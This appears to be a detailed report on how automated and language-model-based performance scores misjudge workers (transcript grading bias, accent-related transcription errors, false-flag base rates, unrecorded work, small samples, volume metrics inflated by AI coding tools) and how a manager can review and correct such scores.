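There is little independent evidence on how well language models grade employees' calls. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues provide the most direct figures, but they work at Observe.AI, a contact-centre software company, and their collection of real calls is not public. They tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts from 12 fields, including healthcare and financial technology, using 30 checklist questions. The models agreed with human answers 82% of the time on average, ranging from 66% for the weakest model to 94% for the best.

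These figures come from a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers. In ordinary work, most employees pass most questions. If a model were 82% accurate on both passes and failures, and employees really failed 5% of the questions, about 81% of the failures it reported would be false. At 94% accuracy, more than half would still be false. Newer models may do better, but the share of false failures would remain high unless they very rarely marked good work as failing.

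The study mainly tested whether irrelevant details changed the verdict. The researchers changed one detail in a transcript, such as the agent's name, and asked the model the same question again. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the answers flipped, depending on the model. Some of that is chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. But for the steadiest model, Claude 4 Sonnet, repeating the question unchanged flipped only 1.3% of the answers, compared with 5.4% when a detail changed.

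| What the researchers changed | Answers that flipped, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name plus phrases suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Agent's gender | 6.8% |
| Agent's earlier quality scores | 9.0% |
| Description of the customer | 9.6% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

The coaching notes had the largest effect. If the model's input includes an old note that an agent "needs more empathy", the note can affect how the model grades a call in which she was kind, so one wrong assessment can lead to another. An employer can avoid this by leaving earlier notes and scores out of the input. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of consistency. Four models with accuracies between 79% and 83% had flip rates from 6.3% to 10.9%, so a company needs to test for both.

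Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three human graders on 242 retail and telecom conversations handled by automated voice agents rather than employees. The researchers work at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. The models' average scores for how efficiently a conversation moved along were close to the human graders' scores. But their scores for the customer's experience were about twice as high as the graders'. In the telecom conversations, their scores for whether the agent had reached the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors were four to nine times as high as the graders'.

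Similar averages don't prove that people and models agreed on individual conversations, because a model can score one call too low and the next too high. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other. In one set of telecom conversations, their average counts of the turns the agent needed to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

### Accents and transcription errors

A model that grades a transcript is limited by the transcript's accuracy. The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial recognisers on speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States.

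| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian American | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

An earlier test by Koenecke and colleagues, which *TRIDENT* (2025) summarises, found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems. The gap in the newer study is smaller, but it used different recordings, so the two results don't establish that recognisers have become fairer. The choice of recogniser clearly matters, because in the newer study Amazon's had a lower error rate for its worst group than any of the other three had for its best group.

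People speaking a second language face a similar problem. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested five recent recognisers and found an average error rate of 0.7% for US speakers and much higher rates for every non-native group. The rates were lower for Hindi speakers than for Chinese and Vietnamese speakers.

These studies measured transcripts, so they don't show how many employees get a lower quality score because of their accent. A speech recogniser can drop every "um" without affecting a grade, but if it changes "not covered" to "now covered", a correct explanation looks like a serious error. *Beyond WER* (2026) points out that few studies of accented speech report whether names and other specific terms, which carry most of the meaning, are transcribed correctly.

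Suppose two handlers each make errors on 5% of their calls. The software wrongly marks 5% of one handler's good calls as errors, but 8% of the other's, because it often transcribes her speech incorrectly. By the checker arithmetic, it will report error rates of 9.3% and 12.1%. Correcting both with the same false-alarm rate, *f*, of 5% would give 5.0% and 8.4%, so the company would wrongly conclude that the second handler makes more errors. To avoid this, it would have to estimate *f* separately for groups of speakers, which takes many more human-graded calls and may require sensitive information about employees. Choosing a speech recogniser that works well for all the company's staff is probably easier.

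Another option is a model that listens to the recording directly. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) tests this approach by treating the model as a fourth rater alongside three people. The test includes American, British, Indian, French and Italian accents, and adds 57 clips with deliberate defects. The paper's recordings also involve automated agents, but an employer could run a similar test on its own calls.

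### Language models as performance raters

A company can also ask a language model to rate a person's overall performance. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (IZA Discussion Paper 18371), tested this with one model, GPT-5-mini, on three datasets, each with a clearer standard for good performance than the one before.

The first set was the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The prompt named the executive and the company, gave no performance figures, and asked for a rating from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding") of the executive's work in 2024. About 60% got a 3, and almost nobody got a 1. Human managers are similarly lenient and also favor the middle of the scale.

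This pattern might be correct on an ordinary scale, since most chief executives could be meeting expectations. So the researchers also told the model to follow a set distribution, giving a 5 to the best fifth of executives, a 4 to the next fifth, and so on. The model should then have given a 1 to 20% of them and a 2 to another 20%, but it gave a 1 to 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%. The average rating rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.6.

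When the model rated executives together in groups of three or five, its ratings were more spread out but still lenient. Even in groups of five with the prescribed distribution, only 0.8% of executives received a 1. Average ratings rose again, by about 0.2 points on the ordinary scale and 0.1 on the one with the prescribed distribution, because the extra spread came mainly from more high ratings.

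For the second set, the researchers had GPT-5-mini write applications for three entry-level jobs, specifying how good each should be on a five-level scale. A separate run of the model then rated them without being given the intended level. On the ordinary scale, it mostly gave the applications meant to be worst a 2 or 3 instead of a 1. For this set, rating in groups lowered the ratings. In groups of five, the average fell by 0.27 points on the ordinary scale and by 0.49 with the prescribed distribution.

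With the prescribed distribution and groups of five, the model placed about 20% of the applications at each level, as instructed. IZA@LISER's summary of the paper, *AI as the evaluator* (2026), says the model still tended to avoid the bottom level even when prompted, but this result shows that using groups of five largely corrected that.

More widely spread ratings are not necessarily more accurate. On the ordinary scale, rating five applications together reduced the average distance between the rating and the intended level from 0.75 to 0.51 points. Prescribing a distribution by itself had hardly any effect on accuracy. A prescribed distribution also suited this experiment unusually well because the researchers had created roughly equal numbers of applications at each level, and a real team may not divide so evenly. The test was also somewhat circular because the same model wrote and rated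 the applications, and it may apply the same criteria for a bad application in both tasks.

The third set, from an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, had an objective standard. Online workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images spread over ten pages. Human raters saw a worker's result on one random page and estimated the percentage correct across all ten. They also knew the average for all workers, 42.5%, and how widely the results varied. Rilke and Sliwka gave the model the same information.

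When first asked to rate workers on an ordinary scale from 1 to 5, the model still gave 56.5% of them a 3. Prescribing a distribution removed both its leniency and its preference for the middle, even though it rated each worker separately. It could place a worker in the right fifth because it had information on how everyone else had done.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with people's on the scale from 0 to 100. For a worker who got 3 of the 10 images right on the page the rater saw, the best estimate for all ten pages is higher than 30%, because an unusually low result on one page is partly bad luck. The model's ratings for such a worker averaged about 36, close to the best estimate. Human ratings averaged about 35, but different people gave very different ratings for identical results. When the human raters knew that their rating would determine the worker's bonus, their average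 rose by almost 10 points, to about 45. Telling the model about the bonus made no difference.

The model was considerably more accurate than the human raters. After adjusting for how misleading the single page was, its ratings were 8.9 points closer to workers' true results than the human ratings when there was no bonus, and 12.6 points closer when there was one. When the page matched the worker's overall result exactly, the estimated average error without a bonus was 12.9 points for people and 4.0 for the model. With a bonus, it was 17.2 for people and 4.6 for the model.

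This is good evidence that a language model can combine a few relevant numbers more consistently than people do, but it doesn't show that the employer needs a language model to do so. A simple formula, 20.2 plus 0.525 times the percentage correct on the page, accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the model's ratings. An employer with records like these could fit such a formula, and an employee could check the result with a calculator.

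The experiment also left out information that a manager might have but the records might not contain. The ten pages were the workers' entire job, and the human raters knew nothing else about the workers. A model given only the claims handler's records would miss her five hours of teaching.

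## How the scores misjudge people

Wrong scores have five common causes: missing records (such as those of the claims handler's teaching), conditions outside the worker's control, chance, measures that leave out part of the job, and mistakes in the formula or its code. An employer needs to know which cause it is dealing with, because more data will reduce the effect of chance but won't account for work that is never recorded.

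### How many flags are wrong

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 workers are below the standard. The company's system flags 80% of those 50 and 5% of the other 950.

| | Below the standard | Meet the standard | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 902.5 | 912.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system flags about 88 people, and 54% of the flags are wrong. As with the automated file checker, this happens because one group is much larger than the other. Here, the workers who shouldn't be flagged far outnumber those who should. The company could truthfully report that its system classifies 94% of workers correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly.

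If 200 of the 1,000 workers were below the standard, 20% of the flags would be wrong, compared with 86% if only 10 were. A manager should therefore be more sceptical of a flag in an experienced, carefully chosen team than in one where many people are struggling.

Acting only when the system flags someone two months in a row would cut the share of wrong flags to about 7%, if each month's errors were independent of the previous month's. But if the wrongly flagged workers are the ones who train newcomers every month, the system will flag all of them again, and more than half of the double flags will be wrong.

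### Missing and faulty records

*The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews and hundreds of written accounts from workers. Kantor and Sundaram found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity. The most urgent complaint, in both low-paid and highly paid jobs, was that the software missed work done away from the computer and measured complicated work badly.

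Jessica Hornig supervised two dozen social workers and therapists who treated people with drug addiction at UnitedHealth Group, a health insurance company. She said their laptops marked them "idle" if they stopped typing for more than a short while, even during sensitive conversations with patients. The company also rated social workers from 1 to 5 on how long they were digitally active, and the ratings affected their pay. A social worker who typed throughout a conversation would therefore score higher than one who put the laptop aside and listened.

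Carol Kraemer, a finance executive, worked for a company that paid her only for time when its software detected work. She said she had to spend 55 or 60 hours at her computer before the software had counted 40, though some of the uncounted time went on chatting with colleagues. She could request payment for offline work, but employees said managers did not always encourage such requests.

Much smaller gaps can lead to a wrong flag. If a claims handler works at 95% of the expected pace and the company requires 90%, just under two hours of work outside the system in a 35-hour week is enough to put her below the requirement.

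A missing record usually shows up as a disagreement between two records. For example, the activity log shows a gap while a calendar or telephone log shows that the worker was with a client. A manager who knows the work can often recognise the problem, but correcting it may take a long time. Hornig's team spent hours each week compiling alternative records and struggled to keep up without neglecting their main work.

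Linda Eusebi, who also worked at UnitedHealth, said her computer sometimes stuck in "idle" mode all night while shutting down, which distorted her figures. Her managers knew about such problems but couldn't fix them, so they reminded staff to jiggle their mice during meetings and training sessions. The false activity this added to the records may have made the scores more accurate, but it would also have made the original fault harder to find later.

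These accounts come from people who chose to speak to reporters, so they show how errors arise but not how common they are. UnitedHealth's spokesman said the company considered several factors in its evaluations. Activity records can also make poor workers look good. In Marketplace's *Some employers are using software to remotely monitor worker productivity* (2022), Kantor described remote workers who secretly held two jobs or paid someone else to do their work. A company that looks only at activity could easily miss them, because the software still records typing.

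### Conditions outside the worker's control

A complete record can still produce an unfair score if some people have harder work or worse conditions. The insurance company's standard time of 45 minutes per complex claim is the average for an ordinary mix, in which one in ten takes 90 minutes and the rest take 40. If the company gives its most experienced handler the difficult ones, so that 8 of her 20 take 90 minutes, she needs 20 hours for work that counts as 15 and will look slow.

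Kantor and Sundaram found a similar problem among hospice chaplains at Allina Health, a nonprofit in Minnesota. Each morning the chaplains estimated how many "productivity points" they would earn that day, and each evening software calculated whether they had met their goals. A chaplain could earn many points in a nursing home, but not by visiting patients who lived alone and were spread across a large metropolitan area. Patients also cancelled, broke down or died, so a chaplain could miss the goal without doing anything wrong.

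Employees' assignments can affect their scores even when everyone has the same tools. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company's pull requests, the code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. After developers adopted AI coding tools, they submitted about 44% more pull requests in repositories (collections of code) that the company had created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was about 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause. Either way, a ranking by pull requests would favor developers who worked on newer code.

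Some American schools have tried to remove such differences with value-added models, which estimate how much a teacher contributed to pupils' test scores after adjusting for other influences. The Economic Policy Institute describes a study that ran such a model backwards and found that pupils' fifth-grade teachers were good predictors of their fourth-grade scores. These teachers can't have affected scores from the year before, so the model was picking up something else, perhaps the way schools assign pupils to classes. The adjustments were therefore incomplete, although the study doesn't measure how wrong any one teacher's score was.

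Errors of this kind tend to affect groups. Everyone who uses an old scanner may score poorly, or one person's score may fall when she moves to nights and recover when she moves back. A team leader probably knows if a scanner is broken. But if her whole team works nights, she can't see from their scores that the shift lowers them. She would need figures from teams that do similar work on other shifts.

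### Chance in small samples

Suppose an auditor checks ten of the claims handler's files and finds one error, which gives her a quality figure of 90% and a combined score of 86.4, below the threshold of 88. If the auditor had happened to pick ten files without errors, her quality figure would have been 100% and her combined score 89.4, and she would have passed.

The uncertainty is much larger than the 10 percentage points that one file represents. Statisticians usually express it as a 95% confidence interval, a range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For one error in ten files, that range is about 0.3% to 45%. If the handler's true rate were 0.3%, only about one in 40 ten-file audits would find at least one error. If it were 45%, only about one in 40 would find one error or none. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the handler makes errors in a few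 files per thousand or in nearly half of them.

| Files checked | Errors found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% |

An auditor who checks four of the handler's files each week will need 25 weeks to check 100, and even then the upper limit of the estimated error rate will be more than three times the lower limit. Small audits can also miss poor work. If a handler makes errors in 15% of her files, an audit of ten files will find no errors about one time in five.

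Checking more files from the same week doesn't remove the effect of chance events that affect the whole week. Kane, Staiger and Geppert (2002) give the example of a dog barking on the day of a school test. The noise can disturb everyone in the room, so testing more pupils there won't cancel its effect, but testing on another day might. Similarly, if the handler works with flu for a week, auditing every file from that week will measure that week's work accurately but her usual work poorly.

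Changes between periods are even less reliable, because chance affects both results. Kane and colleagues call single-year changes in test performance "very unreliable indicators" of a school's long-term direction. Amazon's French warehouses sent letters to workers whose weekly performance had fallen by more than 10%. A worker whose weekly scores average 90, with a standard deviation of 3 points, has about a 1.3% chance of such a fall in any given week. With 1,000 such workers, the company would send about 13 letters a week even if nobody's underlying performance had changed.

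Scores that move up and down while the work stays the same are a sign of chance. In San Diego, according to American RadioWorks' *Testing Teachers*, 13% of the teachers whose pupils made the smallest gains one year had the highest gains the next. If each of those groups was a fifth of the teachers, pure chance would have produced 20%. The scores therefore contained some information about teachers, but not enough to place an individual reliably from one year to the next.

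A manager can't tell from a single score whether it was low by chance, and the scores that follow may mislead her. Suppose she coaches a worker whose true average is 90 every time the weekly score falls below 88. Even if the coaching does nothing, the flagged weeks will average about 86 and the weeks after them 90, so it will seem to have added about four points.

### Teacher scores with one and three years of data

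Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, used formulas and simulations to estimate how often chance would misclassify upper elementary school teachers in a system that compares them with their district's average. Such a system can single out a teacher who is really average, or overlook one who is much weaker or stronger. The rate of each error was about 35% with one year of data and about 25% with three.

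Longer records help because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Suppose a weak teacher and an average one differ by a fixed amount, and the system sets its cutoff halfway between their true values. Chance typically moves each teacher's result by an amount called the standard error. If results follow a bell curve and 35% fall on the wrong side of the cutoff, the cutoff is 0.385 standard errors from each true value.

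Averaging *k* years of independent results divides the standard error by √*k*, so the line is now 0.385 × √*k* standard errors away. The error rate becomes:

error rate = Φ(−0.385 × √*k*)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With three years of data, the formula gives Φ(−0.667), or 25%, which matches the simulations. By the same formula, reducing both error rates to 10% would take 11 years of data, and a teacher may change a great deal in that time.

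Schochet and Chiang's error rates for teachers don't apply directly to productivity scores. A claims handler may close 90 files in a week, and a warehouse scanner may record far more events, so chance can affect volume figures less than it affects a teacher's yearly result. But the same records may contain very few audited files or complaints, which makes the quality figure much less certain.

### Measures that leave out part of the job

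The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, how rewarding one part of a job can make people neglect another. Suppose a claims handler divides her effort between closing claims, which the company measures, and explaining decisions to customers, which it doesn't. She spends *t*₁ hours on the first and *t*₂ on the second. The company pays a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of closed claims, and the burden of work to her, *C*, depends only on her total hours. She therefore chooses her hours to make this as large as possible:

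*b* × *t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Moving an hour from explaining to closing leaves her total hours unchanged and earns her the bonus *b*. She gains by moving every hour, so even a small bonus can stop her from explaining anything. Without the bonus, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and may be willing to divide her time as the company asks.

Holmström and Milgrom also assumed that people will do some work without a bonus. A fixed wage can then be better than performance pay when the unmeasured task is essential. The employer could also give the two tasks to different people, so that the bonus can't draw anyone away from the customers. Measuring both tasks would help, but only if the second measure is good enough.

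The formula is extreme because it leaves out professional pride and concern for customers. Allina's chaplains behaved less mechanically, but the points still affected them. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, while taking part in a funeral earned one and three-quarters. Some chaplains risked a reprimand by giving up points to see patients who needed a visit. Heather Thonvold told Kantor and Sundaram that she sometimes did "spiritual care drive-bys", looking in on a sleeping patient, speaking to the nurse and counting it as a visit.

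Thonvold and another chaplain eventually quit because of the points system. Allina said that workloads were more balanced and patient satisfaction had risen since the change. Even if both claims are true and the system made the work fairer for most chaplains, it may have discouraged long conversations with some of the patients who most needed them. The points can't show whether it did, because they don't measure what happens during a visit.

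The warning sign is a measured result that rises while the outcome it should produce stays the same or gets worse. For instance, a worker might close more claims but have more of them reopened. A manager can see this by examining the finished work or hearing from the people who use it, but if she looks only at the dashboard, the worker will appear to have improved.

### AI tools and the amount of work people produce

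AI coding tools can quickly raise the measured volume of work without anyone trying to cheat. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table gives the estimates for developers who used code-completion tools, agents that write code alongside them, and agents that work on their own.

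| Measure | Amount after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Suppose two equally good developers each make 100 commits and 10 releases a year. One adopts the tools and gets the average gain, so she now makes 280 commits and 13 releases. Her colleague makes 36% as many commits as she does but 77% as many releases. Scoring them by commits would greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

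Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still have to do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. If a release takes ten hours of writing and ten hours of review, making the writing ten times faster reduces the total from 20 hours to 11. Even if the writing took no time, the number of releases could at most double unless review also became faster.

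The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total use in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of the four. This suggests that even counting releases can overstate useful output, though people may need more time to discover new apps. The study had only indirect measures of quality and did not cover software that companies build for their own use.

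The size of AI's effect on coding is still uncertain. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used a program to identify AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Their method and measure of output were different, so the estimates are hard to compare directly. Demirer and colleagues saw activity rise much faster than releases within one study, which is more useful for choosing a performance measure.

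The company that He and colleagues studied had made a volume measure its official target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double, within a year, their number of merged pull requests (code changes that become part of the product). Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After accounting for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers' main estimate was that AI had raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

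The researchers found no sign that people had divided one change into several small ones, although a target like this can encourage it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. These checks are good evidence against gaming, but He and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show how valuable the extra code was.

The target also left out the work of reviewing code. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A developer who spends a day checking colleagues' code adds nothing to her count, even if she prevents a serious fault.

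AI can also make it harder for managers to tell from finished work what an employee contributed. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports a survey in which 63% of business leaders in Singapore said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution. Monday.com, which sells work-management software, commissioned the survey, so the figure warrants some caution. Of the leaders who had changed their evaluations, 75% rewarded how often someone used AI. Employees can use AI more often without doing better work, much as they can raise an activity score by moving a mouse.

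### Mistakes in the formula or code

In December 2013, the Washington, D.C., public school system disclosed that an outside firm had miscalculated some of its teachers' value-added scores for the previous school year. *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013) reports that 22 teachers received ratings that were too low and another 22 received ratings that were too high. The school system had fired one teacher because of the error and was trying to reinstate the teacher.

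The error affected 44 teachers, or 10% of those who received value-added scores. The school system emphasised that this was only about 1% of its 4,000 teachers, but most of the 4,000 weren't scored. For an employer checking how reliable its formula is, the error rate among scored employees is the better measure, because employees without scores can't have wrong ones.

Education Next's *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed Up DC IMPACT Ratings* reports that the head of personnel, Jason Kamras, blamed "a programming error" by the firm Mathematica Policy Research. The value-added score made up 35% of a teacher's evaluation. A school principal would have had little chance of finding the error, because a low score could look plausible and running the same program again would have produced the same wrong number.

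A coding error may cause a sudden change in many people's scores after a software update. But the change may not be visible in the team's average if some scores rise and others fall, as they did in Washington. A more reliable check is to calculate a score separately from the same records and compare it with the official one. A manager could do this with a calculator for a formula as simple as the insurance company's, but she would probably need a statistician and data on many other teachers for a value-added model.

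Teachers could also get a correctly calculated score that they had no reason to expect, because the school system had not clearly communicated its formula. In a letter to the teachers' union, which HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* prints in full, Kamras explains that teachers received separate observation scores from administrators and from specialists called master educators. The policy gave the administrators' scores a weight of 60% and the master educators' scores 40%. For example, a teacher with 2.5 from administrators and 3.5 from master educators would get 2.9 under the policy but 3.0 from a simple average.

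The school system recalculated the observation scores with a simple average, but only for teachers whose scores would rise. It treated the value-added error the same way. Teachers whose scores had been too low got corrected reports and any bonuses they had missed. The school system did not penalize teachers whose scores had been too high or tell them about the recalculation. This protected people who had done nothing wrong but left half of the known errors uncorrected.

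## How a manager reviews and corrects a score

The Washington school system could correct its teachers' scores because somebody had already found the mistake. A manager who sees a flag on one worker usually doesn't know whether there is a mistake. She has to choose which scores to examine, gather the records behind them, look for likely errors and hear the worker's account before she corrects the calculation or leaves it unchanged.

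### Choosing which scores to review

Any score that could lead to a warning, a lost bonus or a dismissal needs a review, because errors in these scores do the most harm. In a checklist on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) similarly recommends more formal oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter checks elsewhere.

Scores near the threshold are also worth reviewing, since a small error can change the result. If chance typically moves a weekly score by 3 points, a company with a threshold of 88 might review everything between 85 and 91. That range would include the colleague who reached 90 by rejecting every claim that needed a phone call. Sudden falls and jumps are worth checking too, since a broken scanner may have lowered the score or the software may have raised it by counting claims twice.

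If the quality checks had missed those rejections, the colleague might have scored 100, and none of these rules would have picked him out. Only a fairly large random sample of unflagged workers can show how many people like him there are. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, about 912 had no flag, and 10 of those were below the standard. A random sample of 50 would miss all ten more than half the time.

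Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most when nearly all the scores are right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, with errors deliberately added to some of the ratings. They disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings, but also with 10% of the correct ones.

If managers reversed results at those rates, they would rightly clear about 21 of the 88 or so flagged workers and wrongly clear 4, a definite improvement. If they reviewed everyone without a flag, they would find about 4 of the 10 missed cases but wrongly mark down about 90 people. An employer should therefore use the random sample mainly to estimate how many cases the system misses. Nobody in it should get a lower score until a second person has independently reached the same view.

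### Judging before or after seeing the score

A manager can look at the score before or after forming her own view of the week. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They gave 150 members of the public in Spain three short criminal cases and asked how likely it was that each defendant was guilty. About half saw a supposed AI system's assessment before judging, and the rest saw it afterward. The system was right in the first two cases and wrong in the last.

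When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing its assessment were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. When the AI was right, 63.2% of those who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone.

Much of the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of those who had judged first then gave the correct answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's wrong answer, but another 67 settled on a medium probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

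Experts compromise in a similar way. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate alone and a second after seeing an AI's estimate. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether or not this improved their answer, and they seemed to be influenced more under time pressure. If a manager did the same after rating a worker's week at 89 and then seeing a score of 86.4, she would end up at about 87.7, just below the threshold.

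A manager can guard against being swayed by a score by writing down her own view before she opens it. If she later changes her mind, she should be able to name the record that changed it. But a worker's presence on her review list may already reveal the result, so the employer should mix flagged workers with a random sample and not tell her which workers were flagged.

Judging first makes most sense for questions that need judgement, such as whether the handler treated a customer properly or how hard her claims were. It doesn't help with arithmetic, such as dividing 29 by 35. It also takes longer, and a first opinion can easily be wrong, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker.

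Another option is an "evaluative" display, which sets out evidence for and against the possible answers instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this on people reporting illegal online content, who had to choose which legal provision the content violated. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with the evaluative display than with conventional explanations. A manager's screen could show the hours worked, the outages and the calendar, and hide the red mark until she has decided.

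### Looking for the error

Each common cause of a wrong score calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | What the manager checks |
|---|---|
| Missing records | Calendar, phone log and messages for hours when the event log is empty |
| Conditions outside the worker's control | Mix of claims, outages, and colleagues' scores for the same days |
| Chance | Number of files behind the quality figure, and scores from earlier weeks |
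| Part of the job left out | Finished files, reopened claims and customers' comments |
| Mistake in the formula or code | Her own calculation from the same records |

A manager needs to know the rules behind a score to check it properly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. The workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, although the rules were on every screen. A manager can easily see that somebody typed 92 instead of 29, but she will notice that the software counted approved leave as working time only if she knows that it shouldn't.

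Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy were wrong, so people were usually right to doubt the AI. If a system gets nine scores in ten right, equally sceptical managers could spoil more scores than they correct, so an employer's most suspicious managers may not be its best reviewers.

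Before deciding, the manager should show the worker the records and ask what is missing, because the worker may be the only one who knows where to look for signs of off-system work. The manager should ask before a warning goes out and before the company deletes the detailed logs, while the answer can still make a difference.

### Correcting the claims handler's score

The claims handler's score of 86.4 came from 29 standard hours of work in 35 available hours. Her manager checks the event log and finds she had claims open for only 31 of those hours. The handler explains she spent the other four training a new colleague, and that nobody entered the time. The colleague confirms this, and the sessions are in his calendar.

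The company subtracts training from available hours, so the manager enters the four hours and lets the software recalculate:

productivity = 29 / (35 − 4) = 93.5%

combined score = 0.5 × 93.5 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 91.8

The score is now above 88, and the flag disappears. About an hour and 17 minutes of training would have been enough to clear it. The manager can therefore withdraw the warning before she finds out whether the sessions lasted four hours or three and a half, though she needs the right figure for the record.

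She could instead have replaced the 86.4 with 90 because she knows the handler is good. This output adjustment would also have cleared the flag, but nobody could check why she chose 90 rather than 88 or 95. The productivity figure would still be 82.9%, so anyone who looked at it later would think the handler was slow. A colleague who had done just as much training under a less sympathetic manager might still have been flagged.

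The process adjustment ties the size of the correction to the size of the error, and another manager can repeat it. Experiments can test whether managers get more scores right this way. The method takes more effort, which could discourage managers from correcting anything. In a study by Beck and colleagues, people reported fewer errors when they had to enter the right figure for each one. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

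Recalculation also has limits. If the handler spent two hours helping a bereaved customer with one complex claim, the formula would still credit her with 45 minutes, and there might be no field for the rest. The manager's best option may then be to change the final score and write down the reason. A manager who wants to do someone a favour can also invent four hours of training, and the recalculated score of 91.8 will look more objective than a 90 typed in directly. The company should therefore ask managers for some evidence of the hours they enter.

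### When the worker's explanation fails

Another handler on the team has a score of 83.8. He did 27 standard hours of work in 35 available hours, with 92% for quality and 88% on time. He says the claims system was down for four hours on Tuesday. If he is right, his productivity rises from 77.1% to 87.1% and his score to 88.7, which is high enough to remove the flag.

The IT department's log shows an outage of 40 minutes. The event log shows that he closed six claims during the hours when he says the system was down. The manager subtracts the 40 minutes, which raises his score to 84.5. She then checks the other possible causes. His claims were an ordinary mix, her own calculation matches the software's, and his average over the past four weeks is 84, so one unlucky week probably doesn't explain the score. She leaves the flag in place, although the original score was slightly too low.

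The employee may have misremembered the outage, so the manager has no reason to accuse him of lying. She has confirmed that his score is below the threshold for the work the company measures. She still has to find out why before she can tell whether he needs training, equipment that is easier to use, or a warning.

The case would be harder if he had said that he spent four hours calling customers from his own phone. The company's records could neither confirm nor disprove that. The manager could ask to see his call list or look for customers' replies in the files. If she found nothing, she might reasonably accept his account once and ask him to log such calls in future. The company should set a rule for such cases in advance, or the outcome will depend on how much each manager trusts the worker.

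Whether she changes the score or keeps it, the manager should record what she checked, what the worker said, and the score before and after. If a company requires a written reason only for changes, managers have an incentive to leave wrong scores alone. Requiring the same short note in both cases removes that incentive.

### What a manager needs in order to do this

A manager can follow every step of a review and still have no effect. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have enough power over the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be in control of her own actions (self-control), and intend to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

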